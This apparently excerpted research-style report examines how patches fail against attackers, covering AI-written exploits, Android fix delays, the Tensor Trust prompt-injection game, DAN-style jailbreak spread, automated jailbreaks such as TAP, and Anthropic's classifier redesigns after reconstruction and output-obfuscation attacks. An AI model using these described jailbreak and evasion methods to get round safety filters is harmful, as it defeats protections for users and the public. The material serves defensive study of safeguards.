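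*Pocevolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an AI system can write exploits from a patch. The system reads the commit and the program's public code, works out the type of flaw and the affected function, and writes a possible exploit. It then runs the exploit and revises its own instructions if the attempt fails. Without a vulnerability report, it produced working exploits for 58.4% of 190 JavaScript flaws using an older model, GPT-4o-mini. The best version of the system reached 85.3% with a newer model, Qwen3.7-Plus.

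Most of that increase came from the newer model. When simply asked for an exploit, without the elaborate system, GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 19.5% of the flaws and Qwen3.7-Plus on 77.9%. An attacker may need little more than a good general-purpose model. Even the most expensive setup cost about $0.25 per flaw on average.

These rates may be too high for recent vulnerabilities. The 190 flaws come from a collection whose newest entries date from 2022, so the newer model may have seen some of the exploits during training. Programs with reported flaws have also become larger. Counting each package once, the typical Node.js package in Afonso and colleagues' 2026 advisories had 6,100 lines of code, compared with roughly 250 in the 2021 and 2022 advisories.

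The patch often appears before users know that they need it. Tran and colleagues examined 26,803 vulnerabilities with a retrievable patch on GitHub. In 97.1% of cases, developers had committed the fix before the vulnerability was published, with a median gap of 18 days and a mean of 147. For Node.js packages, Afonso and colleagues report that the median time between the patched release and the advisory fell from 162 days for advisories up to 2018 to between 1 and 5 days since 2023.

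Keeping exploits secret would not remove this risk, since attackers can build their own from the patch, but it would make it harder for defenders to check whether a fix works. Tran and colleagues intend their system for such checks. They found that 70.2% of the patches they examined included no test files.

### How long a fix takes to reach a phone

Even a correct patch protects a device only once the device is running it. Android phones use a version of Linux as their *kernel*, the central part of the operating system. After Linux developers publish a fix, it has to pass into the long-term versions of Linux, then into Google's common Android kernel, and then into the manufacturer's software for each phone.

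*Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) tracked fixes from Linux to Google's Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones. In the eight cases where a fix reached a phone model during the study, it arrived a median of 181 days after the public Linux fix. This figure excludes cases still waiting for a fix, so the typical delay may be longer. Fixes reached branches of the common Android kernel after a median of 21.5 days, or at least 71.4 days with unpatched branches included. Much of the delay therefore seems to come after that stage, although the medians cover different sets of cases.

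Even users who installed updates promptly would have been exposed to known vulnerabilities. On the day of its release, 64.1% of the Pixel system software that Shehada and Qian examined contained at least one of the vulnerabilities they studied that was already public. Users who postpone updates remain exposed for longer.

Attackers can use AI to turn some patches into working exploits quickly. Shehada and Qian gave an AI agent the Linux patches for 152 vulnerabilities that might affect Android, and it produced verified exploits for 17. Each exploit let an ordinary installed app take control of the operating system. A successful exploit took a median of 14.3 hours of the agent's time and $321 in model fees. Including failed attempts and earlier screening raises the cost to $1,692 per exploit. The agent then adapted some of the exploits to real Pixel phones and succeeded in 12 of 14 trials.

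The agent failed on most of the 152 vulnerabilities, so the 14.3 hours apply only to the ones it could exploit. For those, the attacker still had months to spare. Manufacturers may also struggle to tell which Linux fixes to deliver first, since only 3 of the 17 vulnerabilities appeared in Android's security bulletins during the study.

### Why a learned model is harder to repair

These failure rates do not carry over directly to image classifiers or language models. The plexus-utils maintainers closed their remaining gap by correcting one comparison. They could also state exactly what the program should do, which was to keep every file inside the chosen folder. A programmer can check a patch against such a rule and, in some cases, prove that no input violates it.

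A learned model usually has no single line of code to correct. In the digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked, the same weights made the errors possible and let the model recognise ordinary digits, so a repair has to change them without losing that ability. Even adversarial training only reduces the errors. Nobody can write down an exact rule for which images show a 3, so there is also no complete specification to check the repaired model against.

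When several patches in a row have been broken, a program's maintainers may have missed part of a flaw that they can still remove completely, whereas a model's developers may only be able to make errors rarer or harder to find. Many AI products contain both kinds of weakness. If an assistant's ordinary code doesn't check whether a user may open a file, a programmer can add the check, but the assistant's language model may still follow a malicious instruction in a file the user is allowed to open.

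## What attackers keep after a defence has been patched

After a patch, attackers still have everything they used or learned in breaking the old defence. Someone who gets past a language model's safeguards can keep the exact attack, a text that they can paste in again or pass to somebody else. They can also keep the technique behind it, such as asking the model to play a character who has no rules, and put it into new words. They may also have learned how the defence works, for example that a filter reacts to certain phrases whatever the rest of the message contains.

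After a patch, attackers may still have an exact attack, a technique, or knowledge of the defence. An exact attack is the easiest to block because the patch only has to recognise one text, but it still works against anyone who hasn't patched. A technique works until the defender removes the weakness it exploits, so blocking one wording does little to stop it. Knowledge of part of the defence stays useful until the defender replaces that part, even if everything else changes.

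### Tensor Trust, a game that recorded every attack

The best evidence on what people do with an attack after it has broken a defence comes from Tensor Trust, an online game that prompt injection researchers released in 2023. Each player has a virtual bank account guarded by a language model. The owner writes an opening instruction, an access code and a closing instruction, and the model should reply "access granted" only to someone who enters the code. The game places an attacker's text between the two instructions. If the model's whole reply is "access granted", the attacker takes 5% or 10% of the balance. The attacker can trick the model into giving that reply directly, which is called hijacking, or into revealing the code, which the attacker then enters.

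Every player could also read a history of the attacks on their own account, which showed each attack's full text, the model's reply and the money lost. The game's designers wanted players to use it to repair their defences, and also expected them to copy successful attacks. Players could not read each other's attacks anywhere else.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analysed all 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. Of these, 415,644 were attacks on other players, and 7.9% of those succeeded. In the rest, players were testing texts on their own defence or in a practice area.

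Counting how often players reused the attacks they received would not show that they had learned from them. Active players receive more attacks and also send more, and they could have picked up a popular text somewhere else. Chen and colleagues therefore compared different texts for the same player at the same moment:

1. They took each case in which a player received a particular attack text for the first time. There were 245,829 such cases with a full week of later records.
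2. For each case, they drew up to five texts that other players had sent in the previous 24 hours to similar accounts, meaning accounts with a similar balance and the same language model. The player in question had never used these texts and did not receive them in the following two weeks.
3. They checked which of the texts the player sent to somebody else within seven days.

A player's general level of activity affects both kinds of text equally, so it cannot explain a difference between them.

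Players often edit an attack before using it, so Chen and colleagues also sorted the 271,378 distinct texts into families. They broke each text into overlapping strings of five characters, and measured the similarity of two texts as the number of distinct strings found in both divided by the number found in either. A text joined a family if its similarity to the family's earliest member met a threshold of 0.6. This produced 121,226 families.

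A research assistant who did not know the purpose of the study compared 130 pairs of texts from the same family and judged that both texts used the same technique in 98% of the pairs. For 30 pairs that the method had put in different families but would have grouped together at a threshold of 0.5, the figure was 73%. A family is therefore a group of near-copies, and the same technique can appear in many families.

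### Players copied what had worked on them

Within a week, players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had broken their own defence, compared with 0.03% of matched texts they had never received. The difference stayed between 8.8 and 10.0 percentage points when Chen and colleagues adjusted for each text's popularity and for how often players used the same text without having received it. The first day accounted for 81% of the reuse over two weeks.

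Players reused only 0.72% of failed attacks. Chen and colleagues also examined near-misses, in which the model's reply began with "access granted" but continued with other words, so the game scored the attack as a failure. In a sample of these replies, the research assistant thought 98% granted access fully or partly. But players reused only 1.0% of near-misses, which after adjustment was no different from the rate for ordinary failures. They seem to have cared whether an attack won money, not how the reply looked.

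Near-misses were still useful as hints. Players who had received a near-miss were 2.2 points more likely to try a different text from the same family than after an ordinary failure, close to the 2.6 points after a successful attack. After 58% of near-misses (5,573), the original attacker hijacked the account within an hour, but only 22 of those hijacks used the text that had just failed. The attackers had presumably learned enough from the reply to write or choose a better text.

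Copied attacks made up a large share of the successes. In 8.9% of all attacks, but 23.2% of successful hijacks, the attacker had received the same text before first using it. These attacks succeeded 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% when the attacker was the first person to submit the text. In a further 14.8% of successful hijacks, the attacker had earlier received another text from the same family.

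The 23.2% figure describes the order of events and doesn't prove that players got the text from the attack history, since they might have found it on a forum. Chen and colleagues tested one version of this explanation, that players were learning from their attackers outside the game. If so, players should also have picked up other texts that those attackers were using, but they used those texts no more often than the matched ones.

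Access to a working attack did little to turn people into attackers. Receiving a successful attack rather than a failed one raised the chance of reuse by 0.4 percentage points among players who had attacked nobody in the previous week, and by 17.4 points among those who had made at least 50 attacks. Of the 3,244 players who ever attacked, only six made their first attack with a text they had received. Most reuse was against new victims, and only a third of the cases included an attack on the player who had sent the text. Some texts passed through as many as seven players in a row.

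### How much a changed defence helped

Chen and colleagues counted 12,531 breaches, where a breach is the first time an attack family hijacked a particular account. In the following week, the owner did nothing in the game after 73% of breaches and changed the defence after only 21%. In most of the cases where the defence stayed the same, the attacker could have come back with the same text.

Within a week, the owners who returned had changed their defence after 78% of breaches and used the attack on somebody else after 45%. Many also tested the attack on their own defence, more often after changing it than before.

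When owners changed a defence within a week of a breach, the success rate of attacks from the same family fell from 52% to 22%. The success rate of the exact text that had caused the breach fell from 86% to 36%. The same families succeeded against other defenders 25% of the time in the earlier period and 26% in the later one, so the attacks had not become weaker in general.

However, the 52% and 22% figures come from largely different accounts. The first covers 913 attacks following 309 breaches, and the second covers 9,907 attacks following 1,243 breaches. Attackers who returned before the owner could respond may have chosen easier targets.

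Chen and colleagues therefore made a stricter comparison, using only the 203 breaches where the same family attacked both the target and other defenders, before and after the change. Success rates fell by 24.5 percentage points more against the target than against the other defenders over the same period. The 95% interval is wide, from 13.3 to 36.2 points, and five heavily used families account for 45% of the weight. Leaving out any one of the five gives an estimate between 22.1 and 29.5 points.

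The estimate also depends on what counts as the same attack:

| What counts as the same attack | Fall in success, relative to other defenders |
|---|---|
| The identical text | 47.4 points |
| Similarity of at least 0.8 | 37.8 points |
| Similarity of at least 0.6 (the main definition) | 24.5 points |
| Similarity of at least 0.5 | 16.5 points |

Each definition gives a somewhat different set of breaches, so the gaps between neighbouring rows are uncertain. Overall, though, a change reduced the success of the exact text almost three times as much as that of the loosest family, as one would expect if owners were mainly blocking the wording they had seen. Even the loosest family contains only similar texts, so a change probably reduced the success of the whole technique even less.

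The remaining 22% success rate is close to the 26% rate against other defenders, so the owner of an unusually weak account had typically made it about as vulnerable as everybody else's. Attackers also kept trying, making about eight attempts per breach after the change. If each attempt had an independent 22% chance, at least one of the eight would succeed 86% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and the average probably combines some accounts that were now safe with others that were still very vulnerable. But more than a third of the attempts that reused the exact text still worked, so many of these repairs did not stop even the original attack.

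These results come from a game that rewarded attacking and had no real victims. The players were volunteers interested in AI, and their accounts ran on 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Instant and PaLM 2. They chose when to change a defence, and nobody recorded whether they had opened the attack history. An ordinary company that learns of an attack on its chatbot has little reason to use it on someone else, so the 10.0% reuse rate would probably be much lower there. The finding that a repair works best against an attack's exact wording is more credible, because there is similar evidence from outside the game.

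### How jailbreak prompts spread and decayed in 2023

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in public datasets. They sorted the prompts into 131 groups by similarity of wording. Most groups were small and circulated in two places for an average of 42 days. The larger ones reached seven places and lasted 208 days.

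The oldest large group contains the original "DAN" prompt, short for "do anything now", which tells the model to act as a character free of its maker's rules. It first appeared in January 2023, and people stopped sharing new versions in October. Shen and colleagues suggest that repeated patching by companies such as OpenAI may be why.

They then tested old prompts on three dated versions, or snapshots, of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They used five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups and 129 prompts from smaller groups. Each prompt preceded questions that OpenAI's rules barred the model from answering. The table shows how often the model answered them.

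| GPT-3.5 snapshot | Question alone | Large groups, average | Large groups, best prompt | Smaller groups, average | Smaller groups, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The prompts worked almost as well in June as in March. But in November, 70.9% of the prompts from the large groups succeeded less than 10% of the time, including those that had worked best before.

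The model answered 41.6% of the questions when they came without a jailbreak, so it had not become stricter about the questions themselves. This figure is high because the list included topics such as political campaigning and financial advice, which the model was fairly willing to help with. Adding a well-known jailbreak now made an answer less likely. The model still refused when Shen and colleagues combined the failed prompts with harmless questions, such as what one plus one is. They concluded that OpenAI had probably added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks.

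Three prompts from the smaller groups still succeeded more than 80% of the time in November. Two came from Discord, where some users asked others not to repost prompts publicly in case the companies noticed them. One group of prompts that started on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Secrecy is a plausible reason the three prompts kept working, because a safeguard that recognises known texts cannot block one its makers have never seen, but three prompts are too few to prove this.

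OpenAI's patch stopped most of the exact attacks, but many still worked after small changes of wording. When Shen and colleagues added random typing errors to 5% of the words in the old prompts, the average success rate rose from 10.3% to 38.8%. With errors in 10% of the words, the best prompt's success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. It usually took fewer than ten altered versions to find one that did better than the original prompt.

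*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how fast attackers changed their wording when nobody forced them to. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks from 2023 and didn't update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. That relative increase is large enough that the detector needs retraining, but it still caught more than 94% of the later attacks. The study assumes that attackers don't know about the detector and don't try to evade it. Piet and colleagues also sampled some of the prompts from a website according to their total votes. Older prompts had had more time to collect votes, so this probably makes the wording look more stable than it was.

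### Whether old jailbreaks work on newer models

The famous jailbreak prompts of 2023 are now almost useless against the main commercial models. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested three that tell the model to take on a persona (DAN, Developer Mode and AIM) on 100 harmful requests. The table compares them with two attacks that disguise the request, for instance as code to complete. An attack counts as successful if any of the permitted attempts works.

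| Attack | Attempts per request | Vicuna (an open model from 2023) | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 5 | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| Developer Mode | 5 | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| AIM | 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain request | 5 | 58% | 7% | 5% |
| CodeAttack | 36 | 99% | 97% | 24% |
| SeqBreak | 36 | 100% | 98% | 60% |
| Plain request | 36 | 94% | 8% | 6% |

As with GPT-3.5 in November 2023, the well-known prompts did worse than asking directly. Luo and Han think the likely reason is safety training against fixed personas. This training did not remove the broader weakness that models may fail to recognise a harmful request in an unusual form. CodeAttack, from 2024, still worked on about a quarter of the requests to Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. Neither commercial model is current, and Luo and Han switched off reasoning, so newer models in normal use may do better.

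Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested much newer models from Anthropic. He tried six fixed templates, including DAN-style role-play, simple codes and a request for an encyclopedia article, on 7,826 harmful requests. Out of 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 succeeded against Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 against Fable 5 (0.04%). An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges agreed that the answer was harmful.

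Older techniques did far better when a language model used them to write new attacks. In TAP, published in 2024, the attacking model writes several versions of a request, scores the replies, drops the weakest versions and rewrites the others. TAP got harmful answers to 8.5% of the requests on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5. The comparison with the templates is not quite fair, because TAP can try many versions of each request. But even if each successful template attempt had been for a different request, the templates would have worked on only about 1% of the requests on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5.

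The fresh attacks also did not become steadily less effective from one model to the next. Franco later tested Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, and TAP succeeded on 8.8% of requests. The success rate of a simpler technique, which rewrites a request once to make it more persuasive, rose from 0.4% on Fable 5 to 7.6% on Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer language model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase. Still, a provider cannot assume that a new model keeps all the resistance of the one it replaces.

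In *JailMeter*, which covers a longer period, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families and found that success generally fell in newer models. Some methods also scored far below what their inventors had reported, partly because Huang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model fully answered the original harmful question. Some methods rewrite a question so heavily that the model answers a different one. A lower score than in the original paper can therefore mean that the first test was too generous, even if no one has patched anything.

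Some evidence suggests that DAN still works. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) reports a 31.8% success rate for DAN-type prompts in conversations where people tried to break a model, excluding one unusually easy task. Some of these people wanted the model to reveal a secret word or its hidden instructions, and safety training against harmful answers may do little to prevent that. Most participants also combined DAN with other techniques, whereas Franco's templates were fixed. The result fits the rest of the evidence if DAN is understood as a technique that people can still adapt.

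### What attackers learn about the defence itself

Knowledge of a defence can help an attacker create new attacks after the old ones have stopped working. Shen and colleagues gained such knowledge from a model's replies alone, although the company publishes nothing about its safeguards. The model refused to add one and one when the jailbreak text accompanied the question, which strongly suggested that the safeguard was reacting to that text and not to the question. Altering the text was an obvious next step. A patch can also reveal the flaw it repairs, as happens with open-source software.

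In the game Tensor Trust, an account owner can make a stolen access code worthless by choosing another, but it is harder to deal with an attacker who has learned how the underlying model behaves. Players found, for example, that long blocks of repeated characters could make the model treat the owner's opening instruction as unrelated text. Two of the texts that players copied most often used this method, and they had beaten 73% and 79% of the accounts they were sent to. The weakness lay largely in the model, and 78% of all attacks on other players were against accounts that used GPT-3.5 Turbo. Yet when owners changed their defence after a breach, 91% of the changes rewrote the instructions and only 7% switched to another model. The repeated fixes to Sabre similarly changed components but kept the approach that Carlini already understood.

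Attackers can also succeed without such knowledge if their search method is good enough. The automated search that defeated MELON usually succeeded even without a description of the defence. TAP used no inside information about Anthropic's models, and its successful attacks usually needed only one or two rounds of rewriting. Keeping a patch's details secret may slow down someone who writes attacks by hand, but it is much less of an obstacle to someone who can have a language model try one version after another.

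## Patching a model that its provider runs

The provider of a hosted model can repair a safeguard for all its users at once and look for attacks in the requests it receives, while a developer who has released a model's weights for download can do neither.

The quickest part to repair is usually a *filter*, a separate model that reads users' requests, the main model's answers or both, and blocks what it judges harmful. Piet and colleagues point out that retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. A provider can retrain a small filter much more often. The repair has five steps, which the provider repeats for each new attack:

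1. Notice an attack that gets past the filter.
2. Generate many similar examples.
3. Retrain or adjust the filter, using these examples.
4. Check that the new filter still lets harmless requests through.
5. Deploy it to all users.

### Repairing a filter from a single example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed this loop as an alternative to searching for a defence that nobody can break. Researchers had publicly broken even leading defences within hours of their release, so Peng and colleagues asked how much a provider could achieve by reacting quickly. They used six published kinds of jailbreak:

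- PAIR uses one language model to rewrite a request until another model answers it.
- Crescendo leads a conversation gradually towards a forbidden topic.
- ReNeLLM hides the request inside another task, such as completing a piece of code.
- Cipher encodes the request.
- Skeleton Key asks the model to add a warning to harmful answers instead of refusing.
- Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with examples of a model answering harmful requests.

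The targets were GPT-4o and two smaller open models, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Each had the same filter in front of it, Llama Guard 2, which reads the request but not the answer. In the hardest setting, the defender saw only one successful attack of each kind. Another language model then made 1,000 attempts per kind to imitate the attack with different harmful requests. Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using the results:

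| Method | What the defender changes |
|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Retrains the filter on the attacks, the imitations and an equal number of harmless requests |
| Regex | Has a language model write text-matching rules that block similar requests |
| Embedding | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the requests |
| Guard few-shot | Shows the filter the five most similar known attacks alongside each new request |
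| Defense prompt | Adds a reminder, written by a language model, to the user's request |

Guard fine-tuning worked best. It cut the success rate more than 240-fold for the kinds of attack the defender had seen, and more than 15-fold for unseen variants. The text-matching rules also cut the success rate more than 15-fold for the kinds already seen, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants, as one would expect from a method that looks for particular strings of text.

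Most of the benefit came from the imitations. When Peng and colleagues retrained the filter on the observed attacks alone, 12% of attacks still succeeded, averaged over the original kinds and the variants. With the full set of imitations, this fell to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the imitations helped less consistently, though attacks succeeded about 40% less often with the strongest model than with the weakest.

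The imitations can also be wrong. One was supposed to ask for bomb-making instructions, but instead asked for a household device that could warn the neighbourhood of an emergency. A filter trained on enough examples like this might start to block harmless requests, so a provider should check at least a sample of the imitations before using them.

### Why prepared variants are an easy test

For each kind of attack, Peng and colleagues prepared a variant before repairing the filter. For example, the defender saw Cipher attacks that used a Caesar cipher or numeric character codes, while the variant used Morse code. These variants test whether a patch covers more than the wording its makers saw, but the researchers did not choose them for their ability to get past the patched filter. Even PAIR, which normally rewrites a request after each refusal, could not adapt to the repair because the researchers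 had generated its prompts in advance.

Suppose an attacker could use any of twenty encodings, and the patched filter recognises nineteen of them. A tester who picks one of the twenty at random before the repair will report, on average, an attack success rate of 5%. An attacker who can query the patched filter will try the encodings until one works, then use it for every later request. MetaSecAlign showed a similar gap in practice, stopping nearly every attack in a fixed test set but very few from a search adapted to the defence.

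The 15-fold cut is therefore good evidence that a quick repair can stop variants of an attack, but not that it can stop an attacker who has studied the repair. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know which repair method a provider uses may be able to design attacks around it. The target models are also more than two years old.

More recent work has the same limit. In *Defense-as-Skill*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) automated the repair of a guard that checks what an AI agent does after loading add-on instructions, some of which are malicious. The user, not the provider, installs this guard, but the repair loop is similar. After each round of attacks, a language model receives an explanation of why some succeeded and edits the guard. In repeated runs with one model, attack success fell from 48.2% to 10.4% for the kinds of risk used in the repairs, and from 60.6% to 11.5% for kinds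 held back until the final test. However, Yang and colleagues had collected these attacks beforehand, keeping those that worked on an agent, so nobody had adapted them to the finished guard.

### When the provider does not notice the attack

*Rapid Response* assumes that the provider can recognise a successful jailbreak after it happens. This step is the most likely to fail unnoticed, because the other four steps never begin if it does. Players of Tensor Trust could read every attack on their account, but a provider has to find the attacks among an enormous number of conversations.

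Piet and colleagues tested whether a detector could keep up with new jailbreaks by labelling its own training data. They used 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. People labelled the first month. Each week after that, the current detector labelled the new requests, and the researchers retrained it on all the data collected. It caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless requests. A detector without updates caught 95.8% of the jailbreaks. Retraining each week on human labels instead did not improve the results.

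Retraining a detector on its own labels was less reliable when people had labelled only the first week. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, a detector retrained this way every week caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 99.8% for one retrained on human labels. A detector retrained this way once a month caught 95.6%, about the same as the 95.5% caught by one left unchanged.

A detector that labels its own training data also repeats its mistakes. If it labels a new kind of attack as harmless, that request enters the training data as an example of what to allow. The method worked on the 2023 data because jailbreaks were changing slowly, so most new ones still resembled attacks the detector could already detect.

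Piet and colleagues then tried two automated attacks that were not in the training data, AutoDAN and GCG, which search for text that makes a model comply. Among the attempts that produced a harmful answer, the self-trained detector caught only 10% of AutoDAN's and 14% of GCG's.

They also built a second system, called active monitoring, which looks at what a prompt does and not how it is worded:

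1. It checks whether the main model gave a harmful answer.
2. If so, it separates the harmful request from the text around it, which may be a jailbreak.
3. It puts ten other harmful requests into the same text and sends them to a test model.
4. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, it reports the text as a jailbreak.

Active monitoring caught 95.9% of the successful jailbreaks in the main dataset, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It caught 79% of the successful GCG attempts, but only 51% of the successful attempts using AutoDAN, an unfamiliar attack. It is a useful addition to an ordinary detector, but it depends on recognising a harmful answer, which an attacker may be able to prevent by having the model disguise the answer.

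The study doesn't consider an attacker who knows about the self-trained detector. Such an attacker could look for prompts that the detector labels as harmless, and weekly retraining might then make the detector less likely to flag such prompts.

### What a patch does to harmless requests

A filter that blocks everything stops every attack, so a lower attack success rate means little without the rate of wrongly refused requests. Small percentages matter because almost all requests are harmless. If a service received a million harmless requests a day, wrongly refusing 1% of them would affect 10,000 requests, and refusing 0.1% would affect 1,000.

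Peng and colleagues adjusted the retrained filter to refuse about as often as the original, but its refusals of ordinary chatbot requests still rose slightly in the final test. The researchers used requests from the WildChat collection for both training and testing, and they acknowledge that the filter may have done well partly because it had adapted to that collection. A provider whose users ask for different things might see more refusals.

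An average can also hide a problem for one group of users. A patch against attacks that seek information about chemical weapons might hardly affect most people but regularly interrupt chemists. The provider would be wise to check the patch's effect on such groups separately before deploying it, especially groups that use the model for their work.

### Patching every 24 hours

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how an imaginary developer might plan for frequent repairs. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer collects jailbreaks from its own filters, from the internet and from people it pays to report them. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets if an amateur criminal could afford them. It adds them to the training data of the main model and the filters, and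 updates both the model and the filters every 24 hours.

The 24-hour figure comes from the imaginary developer's plan and doesn't measure how fast any real company works. Clymer and colleagues also explain how to test whether such patching helps. A paid tester who finds a working jailbreak could use it on every test question before the next update. A real attacker might benefit from only a few answers a day, because following them takes time. In the example, the developer therefore updates the safeguards after 24 hours or after three answered questions, whichever comes first. If testers rarely find a jailbreak, the developer can make several variations of each one and give them to different testers. Because testers keep working after the update, this test is closer to a real attack than one that uses a set of prepared variants.

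Under the plan, the developer also has a separate month to deal with a serious rise in risk, if necessary by restricting access to the model. In a simulation with example values, a jailbreak that defeated all the safeguards took three months to push the estimated risk above the developer's limit. Clymer and colleagues call the choice of one month arbitrary. The argument works only for harms that take an attacker weeks or months of effort. If a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, even a daily update may come too late, and the developer would need other protection, such as a check outside the model. Clymer and colleagues leave these faster harms as an open problem.

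Fast updates also leave little time for testing. Overnight, a provider can re-run known attacks and a large sample of harmless requests, but these are weaker tests than hundreds of hours of fresh attacks, which it can hardly organise for every new version.

### How patching speed affects exposure

Faster patching reduces the time a model is exposed to working attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers find twelve new attacks in a year, and each works for three days before a patch reaches all users. The model is then exposed for at most 12 × 3 = 36 days, or fewer if some attacks overlap. If each attack works for only twelve hours, the maximum falls to 12 × 0.5 = 6 days.

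These periods start when somebody first uses the attack, not when the provider hears about it. The length of each one is:

time to notice + time to repair + time to deploy

A provider that updates every 24 hours may not limit exposure to an attack to twelve hours. If it notices attacks at random times of day, the next update comes twelve hours later on average, and the exposure also includes the time before the provider noticed the attack.

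One unnoticed attack can leave a model exposed for longer than all the others combined. Suppose the provider closes eleven attacks in twelve hours each but doesn't notice a twelfth for 60 days. Total exposure could then reach 65.5 days, with 5.5 from the first eleven attacks and 60 from the twelfth. Repairing the first eleven instantly would save at most 5.5 days, while noticing the twelfth a month earlier would save 30.

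Patches that attackers can easily get around also add to the total. If attackers find one way around each of the twelve patches, and each workaround also lasts twelve hours, the maximum doubles from 6 to 12 days. The total doesn't measure how much harm attackers do each day, which depends on what they want and how many of them know the attack.

### Constitutional Classifiers: the break and the redesign

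Anthropic has published results from several rounds of attacks on its own filters. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters built from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content that the model may and may not produce. A language model uses the list to generate training examples, some in the style of known jailbreaks. These examples are used to train one filter to judge users' requests and another to judge the model's answers. To cover a new attack, Anthropic can revise the list, generate new examples and retrain the filters.

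In a test with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, the filters reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system for a week in February 2025, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. No one succeeded in the first five days. In the last two days, four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works across a whole set of harmful questions.

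Anthropic deliberately left the filters unchanged during the week, so the event shows how long one version lasted but not how quickly the company could have repaired it. Participants also had an automatic grader that told them whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would not have such a grader, but would have more than a week.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two families of attack that further testing revealed. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless text, and the model puts them back together. In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, for instance by replacing the names of chemicals with everyday words. A filter that checks the answer without the request may fail to flag it.

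These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions in normal use, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that combined scattered requests with disguised answers. The difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

To repair the defence, Anthropic replaced the two separate filters with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the request. This fixes a general weakness, because the filter can now use the request to interpret a disguised answer, but it took 50% more computation to run. The next version used a lightweight filter to screen all conversations and a more compute-intensive one to check about 10% of them. The final version replaced the lightweight filter with a *probe*, a simple calculation on signals that the main model already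 produces while writing its answer. The probe sends about 5.5% of conversations to the second filter, and the system combines both scores. The two tend to make different mistakes, so an attack that misleads one may not mislead the other.

Paid testers attacked each version. The table counts an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. Running costs are relative to the original design's.

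| Version | High-risk attacks found | Test queries | Attacks per million queries | Running cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Testers found only one high-risk attack in 198,000 queries to the final system. At the original design's rate they would have found three or four, so the drop could partly be luck. The three newer versions together had eight in 993,000 queries, compared with about nineteen expected at the original rate. This is better evidence that reading the request and answer together helped, but the comparison isn't exact, because the filters protected different Claude models and Anthropic changed the questions and the testers'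 rewards between rounds.

The testers attacked each new version directly rather than only replaying old jailbreaks. They found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the reward programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. One group's failure to find a jailbreak was therefore not enough to show that the repair had worked. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. The one high-risk attack they found took 30 hours to find, and a determined attacker could spend that long in a week.

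Cunningham and colleagues also report that refusals fell from 0.38% of real traffic in the first published system to 0.05% in the final one. The 0.38% figure is uncertain because it was an increase of about 19 refusals that Anthropic measured in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and it was not statistically significant. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the original design refused 0.073%, so refusals may have fallen by about a third rather than seven-eighths. Some of the refused requests must have been harmful, so the final system wrongly refused less than 0.05% of traffic.

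They obtained the 0.05% figure from a *shadow deployment*, in which a new filter runs on real traffic without blocking anything, that lasted through December 2025. This is a good way to check how a filter treats harmless requests before switching users to it, because its mistakes don't affect anyone. But the average may again hide a problem for some users, since the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other filters did when Cunningham and colleagues tested it alone.

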